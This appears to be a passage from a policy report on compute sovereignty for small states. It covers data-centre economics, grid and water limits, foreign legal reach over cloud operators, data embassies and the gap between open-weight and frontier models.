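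The European Union nevertheless built its own system, Galileo. EU governments approved it in 2002 over American objections, and it began service in December 2016 after more than €10 billion in spending. Governments were motivated partly by distrust, but they also wanted business for European industry and better accuracy. The argument that Europe should not depend on another country's military was prominent from the start, and France's president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europeans would otherwise become vassals.

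Allies, then, did not fully trust even a promise written into law, but they kept using GPS. An ordinary phone now combines GPS and Galileo signals, and when Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, many users didn't notice because their devices relied on GPS. Small EU members got this protection through the common budget, and Norway and Switzerland paid to join. Galileo's open signal is free to everyone, so small states outside Europe got most of the benefit too.

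The EU also controlled a hub in Galileo, its satellite navigation system. British companies had helped to build Galileo's encrypted service for governments, but Britain lost access to it after Brexit. Few people would have expected the EU to cut Britain off. The British government planned its own system but gave up in 2020, after spending about £90 million studying it.

Access to a rented AI model is easier to cut off than access to GPS. A GPS satellite broadcasts the same signal to everyone below it, so the United States cannot easily deny it to one friendly country. A company that rents out an AI model can close accounts one by one. It also receives everything its users type, whereas a GPS receiver sends nothing back. A backup AI model falls behind within months, while a backup navigation system remains useful for decades. Europe took about 14 years to bring its own system, Galileo, from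 approval to service, and no government could wait that long for a backup AI model.

Fourteen years would be unnecessary if the vendor gave up its ability to interfere, as the United States did with the blurring in 2007. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a copy of the model on machines the customer controls, with no link back to the vendor. A government can already do this with an open-weight model. For the best American models, it would need an unusual contract and, if Washington used the same powers as in June, an export licence.

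## Does cheap electricity decide where data centres go?

Cheap electricity is a fairly weak attraction for companies deciding where to put data centres. Paraguay's pitch to foreign investors starts with the low price of its power, but companies care more about how much power they can get and how soon. This is a problem for small states, because hosting other people's machines takes much more electricity than a government needs to run models on its own machines, and even small states with very cheap electricity have small grids.

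### How the World Bank model works

Lokshin, a World Bank economist, built what he describes as the first formal trade model of compute. He treats an hour of work by one GPU as an export good, like a tonne of aluminium, and works out which countries could sell it and to whom.

He starts with the cost of production, which has three inputs. The first is hardware, whose price the owner recovers over the few years before the chips become outdated. The second is the data centre itself, whose construction cost the owner recovers over a longer period. The third is electricity:

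electricity cost per GPU-hour = power drawn by the chip × overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

The overhead covers cooling and other losses, so it is higher in hot countries. Lokshin also corrects for energy subsidies, which can make a country look like a cheap producer when its taxpayers pay part of the bill.

Lokshin's model also accounts for the time a signal takes to travel between two countries. It treats this delay as an "iceberg" cost, an idea trade economists often use to model transport. They assume that part of the cargo melts on the way, so the seller has to ship extra to make up for it. In Lokshin's model, the delay adds to the cost of inference but not of training.

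The last step is distrust. A bank in Germany may hesitate to send its data to a country with weak courts or close ties to a rival power, even at a good price. Lokshin expresses this reluctance as a "sovereignty premium", a mark-up that depends on both the buyer's country and the seller's. A simplified version of the price that the buyer compares is:

delivered price = production cost × (1 + delay cost) × (1 + sovereignty premium)

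Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2.00 to produce domestically and $1.70 abroad. With no delay, a 20% premium on the foreign hour raises its delivered price to $2.04, so the buyer buys domestically.

Lokshin calibrated the model by filling in its terms with real or estimated data for each of 85 countries. The inputs listed in *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) include construction costs, power prices, temperatures, measured signal times between countries, and World Bank scores for the rule of law and the quality of regulation.

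Hardware made up about 90% of the cost of a GPU-hour, and chips cost roughly the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but buyers in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, distrust them, and this removes nearly all of their exports. Lokshin concludes that a lack of credibility holds these countries back. Credibility here includes stable rules, enforceable data protection and power contracts that investors trust.

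The hardware share is plausible. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm New Street Research that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as their owner spends on electricity. If those were the only two costs, hardware would make up about 88% of the total.

### What cheap power saves

The table estimates the saving from cheap electricity by comparing two power prices, the lower of which is close to what Paraguay agreed to charge Kuntur. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the power figures used. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. The overhead multiplier is 1.2 for a large new data centre and 1.8 for an ordinary company facility in a hot climate.

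| Power price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per GPU-hour, large new site | Electricity per GPU-hour, ordinary site in a hot climate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 7.7 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 10 cents | 15.3 cents | 23.0 cents |

Halving the price of power from 10 to 5 cents per kWh saves a large new site less than 8 cents per GPU-hour, or about 4% of a $2 rental price. Inefficient cooling can use up half of that saving. An ordinary site in a hot country paying 5 cents per kWh is less than 4 cents per GPU-hour cheaper than an efficient site paying 10 cents per kWh.

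Financing matters more than the price of electricity. Lokshin estimates that a gap of ten percentage points in the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require, adds about $0.29 per GPU-hour, nearly four times what halving the power price saves. A large new site with the higher cost of capital would need electricity about 19 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than its competitor's to make up the difference, so even free power would not be enough if the competitor paid 10 cents.

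The estimate of $0.29 an hour is reasonable, if a little high. Woodward and Rogoyski's cost for a large cluster works out at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. An owner who pays that off steadily owes about half of it on average, so ten extra percentage points of interest cost $1,500 to $2,500 per chip each year, or $0.17 to $0.29 for every hour of the year.

A local operator that borrows at home pays more for capital than a large American or European cloud company. A poor country can therefore avoid most of this extra cost by letting a foreign company build with its own money, as with Firebird in Armenia and Crusoe in Paraguay. In both cases the chips are foreign-owned. A state that wants to own what it hosts has to pay the higher cost of capital.

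Phillips-Robins and colleagues reach a similar view of electricity. In their financial model, doubling the price of power costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American site $441 million over the site's life, less than a one-year delay would cost. A Wall Street analyst told them that if a site has power for the chips, "you're going to get demand, whatever the power costs".

### Kyrgyzstan and Malaysia

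Cheap electricity does not by itself decide where data centres go. Kyrgyzstan, with about seven million people, is the cheapest potential producer in Lokshin's calibration, but it has only five megawatts of data-centre capacity, a third of what Firebird runs at Hrazdan, and almost no foreign investment in the sector. Malaysia is in the middle of the cost ranking, yet it is one of the largest recipients of such investment in the developing world, along with India and Brazil.

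The comparison shows that cheap electricity is not enough, but it is weaker evidence for Lokshin's explanation, because he starts from this puzzle and so his model does not predict it independently. Kyrgyzstan is also energy-poor, as well as lacking credibility. Its power is cheap but not plentiful. It relies on dams, and it imports electricity in winter, when reservoirs are low and homes need heat. IntelliNews' *Central Asia in race to close power-generation gap* reports that Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan all want AI hubs and data centres, and that none of them has the generating capacity for its plans.

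Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts just over 4,700 racks, or server cabinets, in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan combined. It names strained electricity and limited data routes as physical constraints that good regulation has to take into account. A country that improved its courts but not its grid would still have little computing capacity to sell.

The IFC's *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026), from the World Bank's private-sector arm, finds that investment goes to places with reliable power, fibre networks, land, permits, finance and predictable rules. The World Bank's *Compute* adds large local demand to the list. Malaysia has most of these and is also next to Singapore, which had more demand for data centres than it was willing to power. None of this contradicts Lokshin, but comparing two countries that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered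 most.

The model also relies on Lokshin's own estimates of each country's data-centre capacity and on an index of grid reliability that he built partly from governance scores. A badly governed country with a steady power supply would therefore look less reliable than it is. None of the datasets he lists records what buyers pay for compute from different countries, so he seems to have assumed the size of the sovereignty premium. None covers how long a data centre takes to build, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues found to be the most important factor.

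Other economists at the World Bank give production costs more weight. De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues treat cloud computing as a standard product that every country makes with the same technology. In their theory, countries export goods that make heavy use of the resources they have in abundance. The World Bank's *Data as a Commodity* similarly describes cloud services as increasingly interchangeable, with competition driven mainly by cost. This view may fit routine storage, or training runs that contain no private data, better than hospital records. Even for a standard product, though, costs include finance, which cancelled the advantage of cheap power in the calculation above.

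Small differences in cost are also encouraging for states without cheap electricity. Lokshin describes compute as the easiest traded sector to enter on cost grounds, because no country is prohibitively expensive. Data-centre companies came to Singapore despite its reliance on imported gas, until the government eventually had to keep them out.

### How much of a national grid one site takes

Comparing a data centre's power draw with a small country's average load best shows the effect it would have there. Average load is annual electricity consumption divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. Ireland's figure comes from 2025 data from its statistics office, the CSO. The others use recent national totals, rounded. The last two columns assume that a site draws its full power all the time.

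| Small state | Yearly consumption (terawatt-hours) | Average load (gigawatts) | 100-megawatt site | 1-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 55 | 6.3 | 1.6% | 16% |
| Ireland | 33 | 3.8 | 2.7% | 27% |
| Iceland | 20 | 2.3 | 4.4% | 44% |
| Estonia | 8 | 0.9 | 11% | 110% |

New one-gigawatt AI campuses are no longer unusual. In Estonia, one such campus would use more electricity than the rest of the country. Even Iceland would have to close smelters or build many new power plants to supply one. The 300 megawatts Firebird plans for Armenia would equal about a third of the country's average load.

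The averages understate the difficulty because a grid has to meet demand on the coldest evening of the year, when a data centre still needs power. The grid must also stay stable if its largest customer suddenly disconnects, which is harder when that customer is a tenth of the load.

A country that wants compute only for its own use needs much less electricity. Syed and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 1,024 H100s needs at most 2.35 megawatts, even with poor cooling, which is about a quarter of one per cent of Estonia's average load. The cluster would have more than five times as many chips as AI Singapore used to train the largest version of SEA-LION. Electricity limits how much compute most small states can export, but it rarely prevents them from running a model of their own unless the grid is as unreliable as Nigeria's.

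### Ireland's rules for the grid

Ireland is a small state that has let many data centres connect to its grid. They used 5% of its metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, more than all urban households. Consumption by everyone else rose by only 8% in that time, so data centres account for about three-quarters of the growth. Their average load in 2025 was about 875 megawatts, which a single one-gigawatt campus would more than double.

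The regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, tightened its existing limits on connections in November 2021. It told the grid operators to connect a data centre only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system, judged by criteria such as location. The commission said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one.

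A new policy replaced these criteria in December 2025. The CRU now requires developers to do the following:

- They must provide generation or storage, on the site or nearby, that matches the maximum power they ask for. It must take part in the wholesale electricity market, so that it also supports the grid.
- They must meet at least 80% of their yearly demand from new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland, and have six years to get these running. Projects that have already had state support do not count.

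Grid operators must also judge each site by local network conditions instead of ruling out whole regions. According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), the criteria apply to data centres requesting more than 10 megavolt-amperes, roughly 10 megawatts.

Under these obligations, a 100-megawatt site running all the time would need new renewable plants that produce 80 megawatts on average. Onshore wind farms typically produce about 30% of their maximum output, so the developer would have to pay for about 270 megawatts of turbines. A one-gigawatt campus would need about 2,700 megawatts, roughly half the wind capacity Ireland has built so far.

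The requirement for generators shifts some of the scarcity from the electricity grid to the gas network, because steady on-site power usually comes from gas plants. The regulator calculated that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, more homes than Ireland has. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) reports that data centres will get a discount if they accept interruptions to their gas supply, and that the regulator expects difficulty finding enough gas during extreme cold. Interrupting the gas on the coldest days could shut down the generators when they are meant to help the grid, unless they have a second fuel.

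In November 2026 the High Court began hearing a challenge from three environmental groups, which object that the policy lets data centres run on fossil fuels (*High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, The Irish Times, 2026). The regulator's lawyers answered that its primary role is to protect the security of supply (*Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026, in The Irish Times). Industry has the opposite complaint. *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a lobbyist who thinks the "stroke of a pen" could fix the delays that deter investors. A policy change could shorten the delays, but it would not increase the gas supply.

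The CRU cites a projection by EirGrid, the national grid company, that data centres will use 14.6 terawatt-hours in 2034, or 31% of national demand. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI ‘require power in excess of that* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee heard a projection of about 35% by 2035. EirGrid's series put 2025 use at 9.4 terawatt-hours, while the CSO measured 7.7. The CSO may miss some data centres because it identifies them partly by searching for operators' names, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the projections are somewhat high.

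### Singapore's quotas and the overflow to Johor

Singapore halted the growth much earlier. In 2019 it stopped releasing state land for data centres and paused new construction on land it had already released. Data centres used about 7% of its electricity in 2020, roughly a third of Ireland's share today. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 and has since allocated capacity in fixed amounts, choosing applicants by their efficiency and what they would bring to the economy.

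Four operators, including Microsoft and the American company Equinix, won only about 80 megawatts between them in the first round in July 2023. A government plan in May 2024 promised at least 300 megawatts more in the following years, with another 200 or more for operators that use green energy. A second round opened in December 2025 with at least 200 megawatts on offer. If the government releases all 500 megawatts of the 2024 plan and operators use them fully, the country's average load will rise by about 8%.

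Ireland and Singapore both ration data centres' access to the grid, but by different methods. Ireland connects developers that supply enough power of their own, so the total capacity depends on how many can afford to do so. Singapore sets a limit on total capacity and chooses which companies get a share. Its method protects the grid more reliably and gives the government bargaining power, because companies compete for each megawatt. It also turns away business, some of which went across the border.

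Johor, the Malaysian state joined to Singapore by a one-kilometre causeway, had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. Three years later it had well over a gigawatt, counting sites that companies were still building or planning. GZERO Media reports that some of Malaysia's data centres serve Singapore, where land and power have become scarce and expensive. Johor is so close that a user in Singapore would not notice the delay. In Lokshin's terms, Johor's iceberg cost of serving one of Asia's richest markets is almost zero, which Kyrgyzstan could not match however cheap its electricity.

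Johor has also begun to ration data centres. A committee the state set up in 2024 to vet them rejected almost a third of applications, partly to protect water and electricity supplies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) puts Malaysia in its group of "energy-hungry" countries, where demand is growing faster than the power system can easily expand. Singapore has thus moved some of its shortage to Johor without ending it. Singapore also takes part of its water from a river in Johor.

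Singapore also imports electricity. Since 2022 it has bought up to 100 megawatts of hydropower from Laos, carried over the Thai and Malaysian grids, and the parties later agreed to raise the limit to 200. The government aims to import about six gigawatts of low-carbon electricity by 2035 from countries such as Indonesia, Cambodia and Vietnam. That is almost as much as Singapore's average load today, and most of it depends on undersea cables that don't exist yet.

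A small, energy-poor state can therefore import gas, electricity or the results of computation done abroad, and the choice depends partly on which neighbour could cut off the supply. Computation is the cheapest to move, because a fibre cable costs far less than a power cable of the same length. Electricity is more flexible, because if a data centre closes, the same imported power can run trains or air conditioning.

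### Water and emissions

Many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water. Syed and colleagues estimate that this takes 1.8 to 3 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers use, depending on climate. They calculate that a cluster of 1,024 chips in the United Arab Emirates, which scores 4.82 out of 5 for water stress, would evaporate 34.3 million litres a year.

That is about 94,000 litres a day. Syed and colleagues estimate that each person in the Emirates uses more than 500 litres a day, so the cluster would use less water than 200 residents. At the same rate per megawatt, a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts would use about 7.2 million litres a day, the same amount as 14,000 residents. A five-gigawatt campus would use the same amount as 700,000. The small national clusters that some governments plan are no threat to the water supply, but the largest campuses could be.

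Cooling technology affects water use more than location does. In the same calculation, submerging the chips in a special fluid cuts water use by 98.3%. Closed systems and air cooling also save water but usually need more electricity, so a state short of both has to decide which shortage is worse.

Syed and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in the Gulf, where more cooling needs more desalinated water, which takes more energy. The loop is weak. A modern desalination plant uses about three to four kilowatt-hours per 1,000 litres, so producing the three litres that cool one kilowatt-hour of computing takes about a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour.

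Water can become a local political issue even where data centres use little of it nationally. The Tony Blair Institute mentions protests against data centres in Uruguay and in the Mexican state of Querétaro. Uruguay, which has about 3.4 million people, was in a severe drought in 2023, and Montevideo's tap water was salty, when people learned that a planned Google site would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. Google later switched the design to air cooling. The institute recommends that governments make data centres publish their energy and water use. Uruguay could have raised the matter much more easily before the plans were drawn up than during a drought.

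Emissions depend almost entirely on how the country makes its electricity. Syed and colleagues estimate that their cluster would emit 9,624 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the Emirates, 1,964 in Kenya and 412 in Sweden. Renting compute in a country with clean power therefore emits much less than building at home on a gas-fired grid, which gives a small state that cares about climate targets another reason to rent. Renting also keeps the emissions out of the state's own totals, because national accounts record them where the power plant is. For the same reason, emissions from an Irish gas turbine that serves users in Germany count against Ireland's targets.

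### Household bills

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. If they need new lines and substations and don't pay the full cost, other customers cover the rest through network charges. They can also raise the wholesale price. In a market like Ireland's, the most expensive power plant needed at a given moment sets the price for all plants, and extra demand brings more expensive plants into use.

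The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026) covers a report which suggests that Irish consumers pay disproportionately more for electricity than large data centres do. The price difference does not by itself prove a subsidy, because data centres connect at high voltage and use power steadily, so each unit costs less to deliver to them than to a remote house. The fair test is whether the charges on data centres cover the grid investment they make necessary. That is difficult to settle, because a new line usually serves several purposes.

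The sums at stake in Ireland are moderate. Charging data centres one cent more per kilowatt-hour would raise about €77 million a year at their 2025 usage, or about €40 per Irish household. A mistake would cost more in a country like Estonia, where a single large site could require a new power plant and only about 600,000 households would be left to pay for it if the company moved out.

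## Who controls a data centre on a small state's soil?

A small state that supplies the electricity for a foreign data centre has legal authority over the building, but often little over the computing inside it. The government of the country where the operator is headquartered can give it orders wherever it works. Governments that license exports of chips and software, mainly the United States for advanced AI chips, control what the site can repair or upgrade.

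| Action | Host state, through territory | Operator's home state, through the company | Supplier state, through chips and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Can send inspectors in, though they may find only encrypted data | Can demand customer records and data | Can make reports a condition of an export licence |
| Tax | Property, electricity and local profits | The company's profits | The sale of the equipment |
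| Seize | Building and machines | Only the company's assets at home | Nothing on site |
| Order a shutdown | Can close the site or cut its power | Can stop service remotely, for one customer or for all | Can stop new chips, spare parts and updates, which takes effect slowly |
| Keep it running if the supplier leaves | Only with its own engineers and software | Can forbid or permit the company to stay | Can license a replacement supplier |

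Armenia controls only the territory at Hrazdan, because the data centre's operator, Firebird, and its chip supplier, Nvidia, are both American. A US order to Firebird could stop the site the same day. Switzerland has more control over its Alps supercomputer, because a Swiss public body runs it and a US order to Nvidia would not shut it down.

Even if a host state seized a cloud company's data centre, seemingly its strongest power, it might not be able to use the machines. The company's staff hold the passwords, and the software that assigns work to the servers is proprietary and may rely on systems in another country. When a fault hit Amazon's data centres in Virginia in October 2025, customers on other continents lost services too.

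The owner's home state can also retaliate. In September 2025 the government of the Netherlands, which is not a small state, took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

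### Counting the foreign operators

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much data-centre capacity foreign companies run outside the United States. They used an AI search tool to ask about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand, and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only lent money or sold hardware.

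Because the projects differ greatly in size, Richardson and colleagues also weighted each by its reported investment, as a stand-in for its computing capacity. These investments totalled $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
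| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

By these figures, the average American-operated project was about four times as large as the average of the others. The main weakness is the last row, which covers projects whose operators are unidentified. The American share would be 48% if American companies ran none of these projects and 84% if they ran all of them. Where the operator is known, the American share is 75%, but that is probably too high for the whole sample, since a contract with Microsoft is more likely to make the news than one with a local firm.

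The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the Emirates announced their five-gigawatt campus and Firebird's project in Armenia. Investment is also an imperfect measure of capacity, because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. Many projects have no published value, and some governments, especially China's, conceal part of what they build.

Richardson and colleagues give an initial estimate that American law could reach about 76% of the world's compute. They take 54% as the share located in the United States and add 48% of the remainder (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76). The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest companies, so it may not hold for all compute.

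Measured by investment, American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. Norway and Namibia, both small states, had American and Chinese operators, and Namibia's investment was evenly split between the two. A government with both is exposed to the laws of two rival powers, but it could move some work from one operator to the other. It would still need chips, and every AI project whose GPUs Richardson and colleagues could identify used American designs.

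### Territory, provider and chip maker

Hawkins and colleagues made a similar division in their census of cloud regions, asking how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. Of the 132 regions with AI chips, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. American firms ran 87 of the 132, so they must have run at least 61 of the 106 outside the United States, or 58%. That is higher than Richardson and colleagues' 48%, partly because the census covers only nine large providers.

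Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also have a domestic company running the site, according to ITPro. The census may have missed small local providers that would add a few more countries. A provider's nationality can also be hard to settle. Exoscale, the Swiss company in the census, belongs to A1 Telekom Austria, which the Mexican group América Móvil controls.

Liu and Turobov found that Switzerland takes part in the AI supply chain mostly through companies with headquarters there, and Vietnam mostly through production. Vietnam has one activity in the chain through headquarters and four through production, including packaging and testing chips for other firms. Vietnam's government can inspect, tax or close those four activities, but foreign owners may decide whether to keep them in Vietnam. The Swiss government can regulate the companies based there, but much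 of what they make comes from factories under other governments.

Liu and Turobov also reviewed 117 policy documents and found that about a third of references to the supply chain concerned just four subjects, including hosting and data governance. A third of the chain's 137 elements never appeared. Governments seem to write much more about what happens on their territory than about the materials, packaging and networking hardware that a data centre also needs.

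Small, rich countries depend most on American operators to host their digital public services, according to *Technology dependence from scale economies* (Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi, 2026), which examined 23,876 such services in 158 countries. American clouds hosted an estimated 81% of these services in Bahrain and 76% in Singapore, compared with 51% in Britain, 26% in Italy, 3% in Argentina and 1% in South Korea.

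Their explanation starts from the high fixed cost of developing cloud software, which a provider has to spread over many customers. A small country has too few customers to support a domestic rival. A poor country can use simpler systems that need more staff, but wages make those systems too expensive for a rich one. A country that is both small and rich therefore has neither option. Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi found that this model fits the data, whereas Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponised interdependence does not explain the differences between countries. The model implies that small states could reduce their dependence by pooling demand. The percentages may overstate the exposure, though, if a museum's website counts as much as a tax system.

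### How a supplier state's law reaches abroad

A state normally governs what happens on its own soil, which international lawyers call the territorial principle. Under the nationality principle, it can also regulate its citizens and companies abroad. Two governments can therefore have legal claims over the same server. Richardson and colleagues stress that whether a claim gives a government control depends on whether the company cooperates and what the governments have agreed.

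The best-known American dispute over the nationality principle concerned data stored in a small state, Ireland. In 2013 investigators obtained a warrant for e-mails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that the warrant did not apply there, and won on appeal in 2016. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to disclose data they possess or control, wherever they store it.

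Investigators still need a warrant to read the contents of messages. The Act also lets a provider challenge a demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia, neither of them a small state, signed the first two agreements. Without such an agreement, a provider has to rely on vaguer arguments about respect for foreign law.

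In June 2025 the French Senate asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, according to the House of Lords Library. He told the senators that no such transfer had ever happened. China has comparable laws for its own companies.

The CLOUD Act lets the American government access data but not stop a service. It orders companies to stop service under export controls, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, or under sanctions.

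### The International Criminal Court

The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies need a licence to serve anyone on the sanctions list. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

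Microsoft disputed that account. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. That statement leaves open whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed the account. Either way, an official in the Netherlands lost his e-mail because of a decision in Washington, and the Dutch government's control over its own territory did not prevent this. The court later chose openDesk, a set of open-source office programs from a German state-owned company, to replace Microsoft's.

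By July 2026 the sanctions covered a dozen other ICC staff (Quell, *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension*, 2026). In September a defence lawyer at the court told the Russian agency TASS that Microsoft had ended its cooperation entirely (Azernews, *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*, 2026), but one lawyer's statement is weak evidence.

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list and gave American businesses six months to end their ties with it, according to Quell's *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026). The same day, the Treasury licensed certain transactions with the court for telecommunications and enterprise software (Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026)). The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), cites a report in the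 Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that American companies may keep supplying and maintaining the court's software and that the licence has no end date. The court can therefore keep its American software only as long as the Treasury allows it.

In an interview in Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026), the scholar Benjamin Thorne says Washington may see the court as an "institutional pilot". If he is right, this matters particularly to Switzerland and Austria, because Geneva and Vienna host many international organisations.

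### Local operators

Choosing an operator with no American parent or business puts data largely beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act, but it is a weaker defence against sanctions. *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), from the Russian trade site CNews, reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure e-mail, gave up its contracts with the ICC in September 2026, before the sanctions on the court had begun. The United States can also sanction foreigners who help a sanctioned organisation, and a small provider that lost its bank or American software could not serve any of its customers.

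Some American companies offer a compromise in which a local company runs the cloud on the American company's software. Meinhardt and colleagues call these partner-operated clouds. The local staff can refuse an instruction from abroad, but they still need the American company's updates, and a cloud without security updates becomes dangerous within months.

The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four sovereignty tiers, whose requirements for European ownership and location depend on how sensitive the work is, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. For Estonia or Malta, a European operator would usually still be foreign, but it would work under EU law, which small members help write and can enforce in a shared court.

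### Encryption keys and contracts

When customers hold the encryption keys, the provider stores data that it cannot read. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft service that lets customers keep their keys outside its cloud and withdraw access at any time. If American investigators demanded the stored files, Microsoft could hand over only encrypted data.

Encryption keys held by the customer work well for archives but less well for AI. A model normally has to process a request in readable form, so the data are exposed in the computer's memory while it runs. Specialised chips can shield that memory from the operator, but the customer then has to trust the chip maker, which is usually American. Keys also don't protect against a shutdown, because a customer whose account is closed can't reach its data.

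Cloud companies began to address the risk of a shutdown only recently. According to Lawfare, the companies had sold sovereign clouds since 2020, but they mostly promised to store data in the region and limit their own access to it, and some promised local staff, though not necessarily citizens. After Trump returned to office, European customers started to worry that American companies might cut them off. Microsoft and Amazon have since promised to challenge in court any order to suspend service in Europe, and they offer compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the companies remain exposed to American law.

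A promise to go to court helps only if the company can keep serving its customers while the case continues. Anthropic disagreed with the June 2026 order and still had to comply at once. In April 2025, Microsoft made a more practical commitment to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Microsoft had to suspend service. Only a skilled partner with its own machines could use that code. These commitments apply only to Europe, so they don't help Singapore or Bahrain.

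Lehdonvirta calls such products "sovereignty-as-a-service" and asks what happens to the data if the company stops providing the extra protection (Aalto University's *Cloud empires mapping the geopolitics of data infrastructures*).

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers abroad over which a state keeps jurisdiction, by agreement with the host. Estonia set up the first one under a treaty it signed with Luxembourg, another small state, in June 2017. It keeps copies of its most important registers, such as the population and land registers, on its own servers in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the space without Estonia's consent, and the equipment is immune from search and seizure. Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered a large cyberattack in 2007, wanted to be able to keep governing even if it lost its data centres at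 home. Monaco, with about 39,000 people, signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

The arrangement with Luxembourg gives Estonia much of the legal protection it would have on its own territory. Estonia runs the servers itself, so no foreign operator can receive an order about them. Luxembourg still supplies the building, power and cooling, and the hardware and much of the software still come from foreign companies. Nobody has yet tested the immunity in a serious dispute.

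Ukraine, a large country, protected its records faster without a treaty. Days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, its parliament allowed the government to move state data abroad, and Amazon and Microsoft helped copy the registers to their clouds. The copies survived the bombing of Ukrainian data centres, but American companies hold them under American law. This arrangement can suit a state that fears invasion more than an American cutoff.

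Estonia's data embassy was built to store records, but a treaty could protect a cluster of AI chips in the same way. An energy-poor state could then put its machines where electricity is plentiful and keep them under its own law. Iceland's grid could easily power several clusters of the size that Syed and colleagues studied. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments keep data centres there under those governments' own laws. Neither country could exempt a foreign government from the conditions of an American export licence, which still apply after the chips leave the United States.

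## Are open-weight models a good enough fallback?

An open-weight model is a set of files, and once a government has copied them onto its own machines, no foreign order can remove them. James Lewis of CEPA thinks the June 2026 order made such models more attractive because "no country can suddenly announce a ban on its use". UK AISI, the British government institute that tests frontier models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can't alter or retire the copy either. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on proprietary ones, but says it may still be a form of dependence.

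Lewis is right about the model files. Whether they make a good fallback depends on how well the model works, what it costs to run, and whether anyone will publish a better one when it becomes outdated.

### The gap in general ability

The strongest open-weight model in general use is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company put its weights on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured its lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on an index that combines many tests. The lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

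Earlier open flagships were 71 to 130 days behind at launch, so the gap is not steadily closing. Raschka also notes that developers may reach these scores privately before they release anything.

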